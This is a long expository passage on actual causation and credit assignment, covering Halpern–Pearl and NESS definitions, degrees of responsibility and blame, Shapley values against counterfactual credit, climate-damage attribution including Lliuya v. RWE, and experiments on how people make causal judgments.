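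Halpern's example of two polluters shows another problem. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it took 50, either company's waste was enough, and the two are a cause only jointly. If it took 80, A is the only cause, because only A's waste was enough by itself. Halpern notes that, for legal purposes, we would typically want to treat B as a contributing cause here. Under the older versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. It seems odd that B's part in the deaths depends on what A might have done instead.

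The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs. Federal law imposes a minimum sentence of 20 years when death results from use of the drug sold. The medical experts thought the heroin had contributed to the death but could not say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, and overturned the longer sentence.

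The Court limited that ruling to drugs that were not sufficient on their own to kill. American courts have long held both parties liable when two negligently started fires merge and either would have done the damage. The Court did not decide whether to accept this exception, because there was no evidence that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. By the same reasoning, company B would escape liability if 80 kilograms were needed, because its waste was neither necessary nor enough. If 50 were needed, *Burrage* would not settle the question.

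### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Lawyers also have a test that deals with the fires directly. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the basic idea in 1959, and Richard Wright developed it from 1985 as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes Wright's statement of it. In simpler terms, a condition caused an outcome if and only if it belonged to some set of earlier conditions that all held and together were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that condition.

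Ann's fire, the dry timber and the air were enough to burn the house without Bob's fire. The timber and the air alone would not have been enough, so Ann's fire is a cause by itself. The same reasoning applies to Bob's.

In the river case, whether B's waste counts as a cause depends on whether we may divide A's waste into smaller amounts, which the test as stated does not specify. It takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish. If A's 100 kilograms are a single condition, any sufficient set must include them, and B's waste is then unnecessary. If we may divide them, 20 of A's kilograms and B's 60 are just enough, and B's waste is necessary to that set.

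Preemption is harder for this approach. Billy threw a rock accurately at a bottle, which seems sufficient to break it. Wright replies that *causal* sufficiency requires more than being able to deduce the outcome from laws and facts. Every condition in the relevant causal law must actually have obtained, and Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

Beckers calls conditions sufficient for a variable to take a value if the variable's own equation gives that value whatever values the other variables take. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it (BS = SH or BH), so Suzy's rock hitting it (SH = 1) is sufficient for BS = 1. Suzy's throw (ST = 1) is sufficient for SH = 1, so a chain of sufficient conditions leads from her throw to the shattered bottle. A chain from Billy's throw would have to pass through his rock hitting the bottle (BH = 1), but his rock didn't hit it (BH = 0).

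According to Beckers, Wright is sceptical of accounts built on structural equations because he associates them with counterfactual theories of causation. Beckers thinks this is a mistake. Pearl reads each equation as a law that specifies what value nature would give a variable, which is very close to what Wright means by a causal law.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) distinguishes several notions of sufficiency, and the choice among them matters. Under one of the weakest, X = x is sufficient for Y = y in the actual context if setting X to x in that context gives Y = y. Billy's throw meets this condition, but so would an unrelated event that occurred, such as Suzy sneezing, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing.

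Even with the right notion, the NESS test can count an act as a cause when it made no difference. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have on the left-hand track. The flip was sufficient to put the train on the right-hand track, which was sufficient for its arrival, so the test counts the flip as a cause of the arrival, which most people would deny.

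Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed a definition that turned out to be the NESS test plus a counterfactual condition: the act must pass the NESS test, and some alternative to it must fail. If the engineer had left the switch alone, her doing so would also have been a NESS cause of the train's arrival, by way of the left-hand track, so her flip is not a cause. But the same condition wrongly rules out Suzy's throw. If she had not thrown, the absence of a hit from her rock would have been a necessary part of the conditions under which Billy's rock hits, so her not throwing would have been a NESS cause of the broken bottle. Beckers accepts that the earlier definition mishandles preemption unless one adds information about timing or probability. His Counterfactual NESS definition weakens the counterfactual condition so that Suzy's throw is a cause again.

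The two traditions may be closer than their disputes suggest. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) built a definition on Wright's NESS test and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time. Those conditions held in every example Halpern and Pearl had considered. However, Beckers argues that the three other attempts to formalise the NESS test are incorrect.

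### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All these tests give a yes or a no, which can be too coarse. Suppose eleven people vote and Mr B beats Mr G. By the 2001 definition, each of his voters is a cause of his victory whether he wins 6–5 or 11–0, yet a single vote seems to matter much less in a landslide. Chockler and Halpern built a graded measure on that definition:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

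Here k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the agent's act. If the act is not a cause, the degree is 0.

At 6–5, each of Mr B's voters is decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five of the others would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree would be 1/501. The degrees add up to 6 at 6–5 and to 11/6 at 11–0, so they are not shares of the victory.

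Under the modified definition, by contrast, no single voter in the landslide is a cause. Mr B would have lost if any six of his voters had switched, so any six of them together are a cause. The 1/6 fits this definition too, since each voter is one of six.

The degree depends on the model, as the verdict did. In the simple model of the bottle (BS = ST or BT), Suzy's degree is 1/2, because we must change Billy's throw before the outcome depends on hers. In the model with SH and BH, her degree is 1, because we only need to hold BH at its actual value, which isn't a change. If we rule out worlds where Billy's accurate throw misses, her degree is 1/2 again.

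Ignorance doesn't reduce an agent's degree of responsibility, so Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting:

blame = sum over situations s of Pr(s) × degree of responsibility in s

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds a live bullet and the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the live bullet. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who fired the live bullet but was certain that his rifle held a blank would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0.

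The average can also combine different degrees of responsibility. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely: the bottle is already broken, her rock and Billy's will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy isn't throwing. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her blame for the shattering is their average, 5/8.

As with Rosa's drain, this moves from hindsight to foresight, which raises the question of whose probabilities to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, his blame is 0 when calculated from his own beliefs. A lawyer might argue that he should have known, since the medical literature documents the danger, and his blame is high when calculated from the beliefs he should have had. The formula works with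 either set of beliefs, so someone has to decide separately what the doctor ought to have known.

Both measures leave out the agent's intentions and the other actions open to the agent. Chockler and Halpern did this on purpose, and give the example of Harry Truman. In their sense, he was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge whether he acted wrongly, we would also need to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

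### The search for a definition in 2025 and 2026

There is still no agreed definition of actual causation. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, call it "still under debate". Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, call the modified Halpern–Pearl definition one of several proposals, but both groups use it. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition was the right one, and that the best one could do was show that a definition was useful.

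No one has removed the dependence on the choice of variables either. In the railway switch example, the verdict changes with the variables even though the physical events stay the same. If a single variable records which track the train took, the modified definition implies that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. If there is one variable for "the train went left" and another for "the train went right", we can hold the first at 0 and leave the switch unflipped, so that the train takes neither track and does not arrive. The flip is then a cause, and Halpern has to appeal to normality to avoid this result.

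Most of these definitions concern variables with separate values, like the 0s and 1s above. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) extends them to quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of a reactor core after its cooling system fails. The paper gives two definitions and proves them equivalent. One comes with a modified but-for test, in which we remove the supposed cause together with the events it preempted and check that the outcome no longer follows. For the bottle, this would mean removing Billy's throw along with Suzy's.

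The test can also take too much computation. To test one candidate by brute force, we may have to try every set of variables that could be held fixed, and 30 other variables give more than a billion sets. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem is even harder under the older versions of the definition.

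Woydt and colleagues present what they say is the first procedure guaranteed to find all the actual causes of an outcome and nothing else. It supposes that the outcome did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values would allow that. In tests on random models, it was practical for up to 15 variables, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially in the worst case.

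Reyd and colleagues give up the guarantee to make the search faster. They adapt *beam search*, which builds candidates step by step and keeps only the most promising at each stage. The method works without the equations if there is some other way to check what happens under a given intervention, such as a simulator. For each kind of problem, users have to write a new rule for estimating how close an intervention comes to cancelling the outcome.

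*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. Its main example is a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank refuses her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her for that, and if her credit had been good, it would still have refused her for being a woman. So neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fixed, a man in her place would have got the loan. Her sex was therefore the cause and her credit was not, for the same reason that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's was not.

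The modified definition requires only that *some* set of held-fixed variables reveal such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues draw many sets at random and average the results to get a graded score. They illustrate the advantage by comparing someone who drops a lit match beside a petrol pump with someone who drops one 200 feet away, setting fire to the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the pump. Both acts cause the fire, but the second can score lower because its effect depended on a fluke. The method can miss a real cause if only a rare set reveals it, and in the worst case it takes at least as much computation as checking every set. The score also depends on how likely each set is to be drawn, which the analyst has to decide.

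## Dividing credit among several agents

We calculate counterfactual credit for one agent at a time. When several agents produce an outcome together, their separate credits can add up to more than the total effect, or to less, as with the two fires.

### Two people and two buttons

Brian Tomasik's *Counterfactual credit assignment* (2013), a short blog post, has an example in which they add up to more. Alice and Bob may each press one button, once. Each press of the green button spares 2 chickens from life on a factory farm. The red button spares 3 chickens, but only if both of them press it. The totals are:

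| | Bob presses red | Bob presses green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses red | 3 | 2 |
| Alice presses green | 2 | 4 |

Suppose Alice and Bob both press red, which spares 3 chickens. If Alice had pressed nothing, Bob's press would have had no effect, so her credit against that baseline is 3 − 0 = 3. Bob's credit is also 3, so their credits add up to 6. If both had pressed green, each would have had a credit of 2, and they would have spared 4 chickens. Choosing the plan with the higher total credit would therefore mean choosing red, even though green spares more chickens.

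In Tomasik's story, Alice goes first and is 99% sure that Bob will press red. She compares 3 chickens with 2 and presses red. Bob sees this, makes the same comparison and presses red too.

Tomasik replies that individual counterfactual reasoning still works if each person allows for how the other will respond. If Alice expects Bob to copy her, she should press green, because together they will spare 4 chickens rather than the 3 they would spare by both pressing red. If Bob can talk her out of pressing red and then presses green himself, he spares one more chicken than he would have by going along with her.

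This is right as far as it goes, but sometimes neither person can influence the other. Suppose they have to press at the same moment without talking, and Alice thinks Bob will press red with probability p. The expected total is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if she presses red and 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p if she presses green, so red is the better bet whenever p is above 2/3. If both have good reason to expect red, both are right to press it, and they still spare 3 chickens instead of 4. (Two people whose decisions are certain to match, because they reason identically, face a different calculation.)

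### The Shapley value

To divide a reward among agents, we need credits that add up to the total. The standard method is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. We imagine the agents joining one at a time and credit each agent with how much the reward changes when it joins. That change depends on who joined earlier, so we average it over every possible order.

Let v(S) be the value of the outcome when only the agents in group S take part, and let n be the number of agents. Agent i's Shapley value is

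φᵢ = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and s is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The "agents" can also be the successive steps of a single agent, as in some work on learning systems.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

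1. The credits add up to the value with everyone taking part minus the value with nobody taking part (*efficiency*).
2. Two agents who would add the same amount to any group get the same credit (*symmetry*).
3. An agent who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (*null player*).
4. If the same agents take part in two projects, each agent's credit for both together is the sum of the credits for each (*additivity*).

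Dividing everything equally would meet all of these except the third, since an idle member would get a full share.

Alice and Bob can join in only two orders. With "presses nothing" as the baseline, the first to join adds 0, because a single red press has no effect, and the second adds 3. Each therefore gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, and the two credits add up to the 3 chickens they spared.

With "presses green" as the baseline, v(S) is the number of chickens spared when the members of S press red and anyone else presses green. It is 4 if nobody presses red, 2 if one person does and 3 if both do. Each person gets

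½ × (2 − 4) + ½ × (3 − 2) = −0.5.

These add up to −1, the change in the total from both pressing red instead of green (3 − 4). But the separate counterfactual credits are +1 each. Given that Bob pressed red, Alice raised the total from 2 to 3 by pressing red rather than green, and the same is true of Bob given Alice's choice.

The −0.5 is a fair score for what Alice and Bob did together. It would be odd to give Alice alone that score if Bob had already pressed red, because she then had no better option.

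### Parfit against shares

Parfit would have objected to using the 1.5 to measure how much good Alice did. "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), begins with the share-of-the-total view and revises it twice, ending with a view that doesn't divide the total into shares.

The first case is the rescue of the hundred miners again, but all five people are on the platform where four would be enough, so each one's share is 20 lives. One of them could save ten other people elsewhere, but compares 20 with 10 and stays, and the ten die needlessly.

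A defender of shares might subtract from her share whatever she takes from the others. Without her, the other four would each have had credit for 25 lives instead of 20. Her presence therefore reduces their total credit by 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves her with 20 − 20 = 0, so she correctly goes to save the ten.

Suppose that only four people can help, all four are needed to save the hundred, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share is 25 and her joining doesn't reduce the others' shares, so on the repaired view she should leave. She would then save fifty people and let a hundred die. To avoid this, the defender also has to credit her with whatever she adds to the others' shares. Without her the other three would have saved nobody, so she adds 75 to their shares, and her credit is 25 + 75 = 100. Each of the other three gets 100 by the same reasoning. As Parfit observes, the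 defender has now replaced the share-of-the-total view with the counterfactual view, on which an act benefits people by as much as they would have lost without it.

The four credits now add up to 400 for a hundred lives. Parfit sees no problem with this, because each rescuer saves the hundred with the help of the others. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, an online essay that defends his position, gives the example of a debate with three judges. If two of them vote for a speaker, the speaker and those two judges are each counterfactually responsible for the win. Each credit is correct given that the others do their part, so we can't add the credits together.

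Parfit also saw that individual credits can be too small. In one of his cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. For him, the people responsible are the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes irrelevant people, such as Fred Astaire in his example, much as Halpern's third condition excludes Suzy's sneeze. But when five people stand on a platform that needs four, any two of them could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups and no obvious way to choose among them.

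His answer for Alice and Bob is that someone who has done the best act available, given what others did, may still have failed to do what they ought. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded it to. This is close to Tomasik's reply and, like it, does not help people who cannot communicate.

### Should anyone try to maximise a Shapley value?

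In *Shapley values*, Sempere argues that people who want to do good should aim for a high Shapley value instead of high counterfactual credit. In one of his examples, twenty people can each be an indispensable part of a project worth 100, or each carry out a separate project worth 10. Counterfactual credit is 100 for joining and 10 for working alone, so people who aim for it all join and achieve 100 in total. The Shapley value is 5 for joining and 10 for working alone, so people who aim for that would work alone and achieve 200.

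The Shapley value can also assign credit when every agent's counterfactual credit is 0. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and each has a counterfactual credit of 0 if the other would have done it anyway. Their Shapley values are half each, which seems a sensible way to share the honour. Parfit's two gunmen would also get half a death each. That may be suitable for dividing compensation, but it would be a strange reason to treat each of them as guilty of only half a murder when deciding their punishment.

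Sempere also complains that a donor who waits until her partner has paid can claim that the whole outcome depended on her money. Shapley values remove this advantage because they average over both orders of payment.

That averaging causes problems when people actually decide in a particular order. Suppose nineteen of the twenty people have irrevocably committed to the joint project. The last person can add 100 by joining or 10 by working alone. Her Shapley values for these options are still 5 and 10, so if she maximises Shapley value she works alone, the joint project fails, and the group ends up 90 worse off than if she had joined. Sempere gives an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value for the money they spend will together achieve the most. The proof cannot cover people whose partners have already decided, which must be common in practice.

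Another objection is that the Shapley value can reward redundant help. Take the bystander who pushes the paramedics aside to perform CPR, a case that MacAskill also uses. Say the outcome is worth 100 if the paramedics treat the victim, 60 if the bystander does (because of the spinal injury) and 0 if nobody does. If he joins first he adds 60, and if he joins second he turns 100 into 60. His Shapley value is

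½ × 60 + ½ × (60 − 100) = 10.

He gets a positive credit for making the outcome worse by 40. If he had stayed at home, he would have got nothing.

A defender can reply that the bystander should count as an available helper even if he stands aside. If he joins first, he could have added 60. If he joins second and lets the paramedics work, he adds 0. Standing aside then gives him a Shapley value of 30, the average of the two, which is more than the 10 he gets for pushing in.

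This gives the right advice, but only because it amounts to comparing totals. The difference between 30 and 10 is half of the 40 that he would have made the victim lose. In general, if an agent's choice affects only what the whole group of n agents achieves, it changes that agent's Shapley value by 1/n of the change in the total, because each agent joins last in 1/n of the orders. The option with the highest total therefore also gives the agent the highest Shapley value, so the agent could compare the totals directly. It is also hard to see why the bystander should be credited with 30 for standing still.

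The result also depends on who counts as an agent, as Sempere shows with an invented case. The government of an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000 at a cost of $100,000. With two agents, the charity's Shapley value is half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. But the government might consist of ten agencies, each of them necessary. With eleven agents, the charity's value falls to 500,000/11, or about 45,000, and its cost per credited vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although its work is the same. The four conditions don't determine whether to count the government as one agent or ten.

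These problems are much less serious when a known group has finished its work and has to divide a fixed reward, because the agreement usually lists the agents and nobody is using the shares to decide what to do. The Shapley value has an advantage as a rule for choosing when many people have yet to decide and will all follow it, but someone who knows what the others will do should compare the totals for each option instead.

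### Removing one company's emissions

Climate change has far more contributors than any of these examples, and people are now trying to divide the damage among those contributors. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates how much individual fossil fuel companies have cost the world economy through extreme heat.

They ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then ran it again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference is the warming attributable to that company, which for Chevron was about 0.025 °C in 2020. They used 80 simulations from larger climate models to convert global warming into changes in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each state or province. They then estimated the economic losses from this heat using past records of temperature and economic growth. In tropical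 regions, an extra degree on those five days reduces growth by more than one percentage point, although the economy recovers within two or three years. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times to reflect the uncertainty at each step.

For 1991 to 2020, the losses attributable to the five largest emitters were as follows.

| Company | Loss (trillions of 2020 dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
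| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |

The five losses add up to $9.39 trillion. When Callahan and Mankin removed all five companies at once, the loss was about $9 trillion, so there is little or no double counting of the kind that gave Alice and Bob 6 chickens instead of 3. The two totals are close because global losses rise almost in proportion to emissions. Each percentage point of all the carbon dioxide and methane emitted since 1850 adds about $834 billion. If losses were exactly proportional, a company would add the same amount whichever other companies were already included, so its Shapley value would equal its counterfactual credit. Splitting a company into subsidiaries would also leave its total credit unchanged.

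The estimates for single events are less certain. The estimated loss from Chevron's contribution to the 2010 Russian heatwave is $2.8 billion, but the 90% range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

The larger doubt is about the baseline. If Chevron had never sold its oil, its competitors would probably have sold more, just as a hospital would have found another surgeon. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade fixed and acknowledge that they consider only the physical effects of removing the emissions. They don't specify whether the company in the alternative world produced no fuel or produced it and somehow dealt with the emissions. The second reading mostly avoids the problem of competitors, but then the result measures the harm from Chevron's failure to clean up, and we learn little about the harm from its existence.

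They also leave out the benefits of the energy because, they argue, the companies have already been paid handsomely for them. And they count emissions from burning the fuel as well as from producing it. This is defensible if we are assessing producers alone. But if a power station burns a producer's coal, the same tonne of carbon dioxide could also appear in the power company's account, and adding the two accounts would count it twice.

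The starting date for counting emissions affects the attributable loss about as much as the physics does. For an emitter responsible for 5% of the world total, the loss is $4.2 trillion if we count from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977 (when ExxonMobil made its first reported successful projection of global warming) and $2.5 trillion from 1990. A court that thinks companies are liable only for what they could have foreseen would have to choose one of the later dates.

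### The Peruvian farmer's case

A German court had to consider a single emitter's share in *Lliuya v. RWE*. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He argued that its emissions had helped melt glaciers above a lake that could burst and flood his home. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he wanted RWE to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his home, matching its estimated share of emissions since the Industrial Revolution. That came to roughly €17,000.

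The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in December 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the risk of flooding would exist even without RWE's emissions. This is the but-for test, which doesn't count RWE as a cause, just as it wouldn't count either of the two fires.

The appeal court in Hamm disagreed in May 2025, holding that, on the facts Lliuya alleged, the risk would have been slightly lower without RWE's emissions, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025). Hamm considered the size of the risk, whereas Essen had considered only whether a risk would remain. If we describe the outcome that finely, even a tiny contribution makes someone a but-for cause. But then everyone who has driven to work is a cause too, just as a breeze that delays Suzy's rock becomes a cause if we time the shattering to the hundredth of a second.

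German law has a second requirement that can exclude such people, *adequate causation*, which limits liability to reasonably foreseeable consequences. RWE argued that its 0.38% contribution was too small to meet this requirement. The court replied that the contribution had to be compared with those of other emitters, and that it was substantial by that measure. (Columbia Law School mentions a ranking that places RWE 42nd in the world.) The court also thought that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s. It did not matter that the emissions were lawful, so the relevant baseline was RWE emitting nothing rather than emitting what its permits allowed.

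Being one emitter among many therefore does not defeat a claim, but Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE landmark ruling against major greenhouse gas emitters* explains that the court would adjust liability to the emitter's share of the causation. The court used a counterfactual to decide whether RWE was a cause, and RWE's share of the total to decide how much it might owe. Parfit's argument gives no reason to object to this, because nobody is using the share to choose between rescues.

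An agent's share depends on which total we use. Slaughter and May's *German court dismisses landmark climate case against energy company* gives RWE's share as 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide emissions but just under 0.24% of all carbon dioxide emissions. If every industrial emitter paid in proportion to its share of industrial emissions, together they would cover the whole cost, although the two percentages imply that they produced only a little over 60% of all emissions.

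Lliuya still lost, because the judges considered the risk to his house too low. Experts appointed by the court put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at 1%. He had proposed multiplying that by two to four to allow for the effect of further warming on the mountainside, but the judges thought the experts had already allowed for this, and that anything below 5% would be too low in any case. Because the claim failed on this point, the court never had to determine how much RWE's emissions had contributed, as Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) points out. The court's remarks about liability do not bind other courts, according to Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025).

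RWE maintains that German law does not allow such claims. In a statement quoted in *Peruvian farmer loses climate case against fossil fuel giant* (Rowling, 2025), the company warned that people could otherwise sue any German company for climate damage anywhere in the world. Comparing emitters would protect most small companies, but it sets no obvious threshold for a large enough contribution.

Other claimants have begun to rely on the ruling. On 22 December 2025, 39 farmers from Sindh in Pakistan sued RWE and the cement company Heidelberg Materials for about €1 million over the floods of 2022, according to Outlook India's *Can Germany's Industrial Giants Be Made To Answer*. The farmers attribute 0.68% of global industrial emissions to RWE and 0.12% to Heidelberg Materials, Gulf News' *Pakistan farmers in long fight to make German firms pay* reports. RWE's figure is well above the figure in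 Lliuya's case. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and no court has yet found either liable. A few days before the farmers filed their claim, *From farms to court, climate-hit communities take on big polluters* (Perry, 2025) reported that no court had ever ordered a company to pay for harm from its global emissions.

The farmers have an easier task than Lliuya in that their losses have already happened, so they don't need to prove an imminent danger. But dividing responsibility for a flood may be harder than for heat. Suppose an embankment could hold back water up to a certain height, and the river rose well above it. The fields would have flooded just as badly with 0.68% less carbon dioxide from industry, so RWE's counterfactual credit for the ruined crops would be zero, while its proportional share would still be 0.68%. The reasoning in Hamm worked because a risk can be slightly lower, and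 a court would have to decide whether it also applies to a field that would have flooded anyway.

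## Checking an attribution against how people judge

When a formal test gives a disputed answer, courts and philosophers often turn to ordinary judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "results from" in *Burrage*. Rose, in *Folk Intuitions of Actual Causation*, lists many philosophers who want a theory of actual causation to fit what people would say. Psychologists have tested what causal judgments people make and whether they reach them by imagining what would have happened otherwise.

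Football's own-goal rule requires a counterfactual judgment. A deflection by a defender into his own net counts as an own goal only if the ball was not already on target, so the referee has to picture where it would have gone without him. Under the rival idea, which philosophers call a *process theory*, people look only at what actually happened, such as whether one object struck another and passed on its momentum.

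### Where the ball would have gone

Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, in *Eye-tracking causality*, compared the two ideas using 18 short clips of billiard balls. In each clip, balls A and B collide, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. The clips differed in how narrowly B went through or missed, and in how narrowly it would have gone through or missed without A.

Thirty people watched the clips, ten for each of three questions, and answered on a scale from 0 to 100. One group rated whether B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. Another rated whether A caused B to go through or, when B missed, prevented it from doing so. The last group rated only the outcome, for example whether B went through the middle of the gate.

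To predict the causal ratings, the researchers used their *counterfactual simulation model*. It removes A from the scene and runs B's path forward many times, with small random errors in direction to represent a person's uncertainty. The strength of the causal judgment is the chance that the outcome would have differed:

P(A caused e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, A removed)

Here, e is what happened to B, e′ is what would have happened to B without A, and S is the physical information about the actual scene. If B went in but misses in three out of four simulated runs without A, the model assigns a 75% probability that A caused B to go in.

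For the main test, Gerstenberg and colleagues took the chance from the first group's average ratings instead of from the simulation. Those ratings predicted the second group's causal ratings with a correlation of 0.92. How narrowly B actually went in or missed had no detectable effect on the causal ratings. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024), a review of this research, reports a correlation of 0.96 from another experiment with 18 clips.

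The two groups even leaned the same way when they were unsure. When it was a close call whether B would have gone in without A, people tended to think it would have missed. The causal group accordingly tended to agree that A had caused B to go in when it did, and to deny that A had prevented it from going in when it missed.

The review also describes pairs of clips with identical collisions but different surroundings, so a process theorist cannot attribute the difference in people's judgments to the collisions. If A had not hit B, an obstacle would have stopped B in the first clip, and B would have gone into the gate in the second. People said that A prevented B from going in in the second clip but not in the first. A theory based only on the forces between the balls has to give the same answer for both.

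Eye movements provide more direct evidence. In the group that rated what would have happened, about 22% of people's eye jumps landed near the path that B would have taken without A. The share was 23% in the causal group and 6% in the group that rated the outcome. The causal question did not mention any alternative, so people in that group seem to have imagined one without prompting. People who looked along the alternative path more often also gave causal ratings closer to the model's (a correlation of 0.79, though from only ten people).

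Gerstenberg and colleagues counted only eye movements made before the balls collided, because afterwards A often travelled along the path B would have taken. People were therefore predicting where B would go without A, before they had seen any outcome to undo. The researchers still regard this as counterfactual simulation. That is reasonable for a ten-second clip that people watch twice, but the eye movements are weaker evidence about how someone looks back on a decision made years ago.

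People's judgments do not depend only on whether the outcome would have happened without the cause. Suppose A knocks into a stationary ball B, which knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. People judge that E would have gone in without B, but still give B a fairly high rating for responsibility. They give little responsibility to a ball that only keeps something else from stopping E, even though they think E would have missed without it. Gerstenberg therefore adds a test for *how* an outcome came about, which changes the candidate slightly, for example by shifting its starting position, and checks whether the outcome changes in any detail.

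A slight change to Suzy's throw would change how the bottle shatters, but a slight change to Billy's would not, so this test distinguishes them. Used alone, it would also count the breeze that slowed her rock as a cause, so it can only supplement the test of whether the outcome would have happened at all.

### If someone else could have done it

Removing a person is harder than removing a ball, because someone may take the person's place. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied this with an imaginary village that builds ships. Each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter who helped had been unavailable, the village would have asked the others in turn. With n other carpenters, the chance of finding a replacement is

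replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the chance that carpenter i would have said yes. The model predicts that people give the original carpenter less responsibility for the ship as this number rises.

In the first experiment, 100 people recruited online rated responsibility from 0 to 100 in 20 scenes. Half rated craftspeople and half rated gears in a machine, each with up to three replacements. Responsibility ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement made the most difference. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was 0.99 for craftspeople and 0.96 for gears. Because people don't morally praise gears, the effect cannot depend entirely on moral praise.

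A simpler explanation is that people just count heads. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also falls with each extra replacement. So in a second experiment, with another 100 people, Wu and Gerstenberg also varied how busy the replacements were. A worker with four busy replacements got an average rating of 69.5, and one with four replacements who had time to help got 63.3. A bare count of replacements cannot explain this difference. (Averaging Chockler and Halpern's degree over the number of replacements who might have been available would also make it depend on how busy they were.)

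These ratings are still far from counterfactual credit. In the best-fitting version of the model, a replacement with time to help would have agreed with probability 0.75. With four such replacements, the chance that none would have agreed is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. The worker's expected credit, relative to a baseline in which she is absent, is therefore about 0.4% of the ship's value, yet people rated her responsibility well above the middle of the scale. They seem to start from what she did and then reduce her responsibility somewhat because others could have done it.

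Some people don't reduce a contributor's responsibility when others could have done the same job. A model that holds every contributor equally responsible best fitted the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople in the first experiment and 17 of the 50 in the second. One participant who reasoned this way explained that a ship needs all three trades, however many people were available.

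A third experiment, with 100 Stanford students, varied how available the original worker had been. An earlier theory, *counterfactual potency*, multiplies how easily we can imagine the person acting otherwise by how likely that would have been to change the outcome. It implies that a killer who was always going to act is less responsible than one who wavered. The students instead assigned somewhat more responsibility to workers and gears that were likely to be available from the start, though the effect for the craftspeople was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

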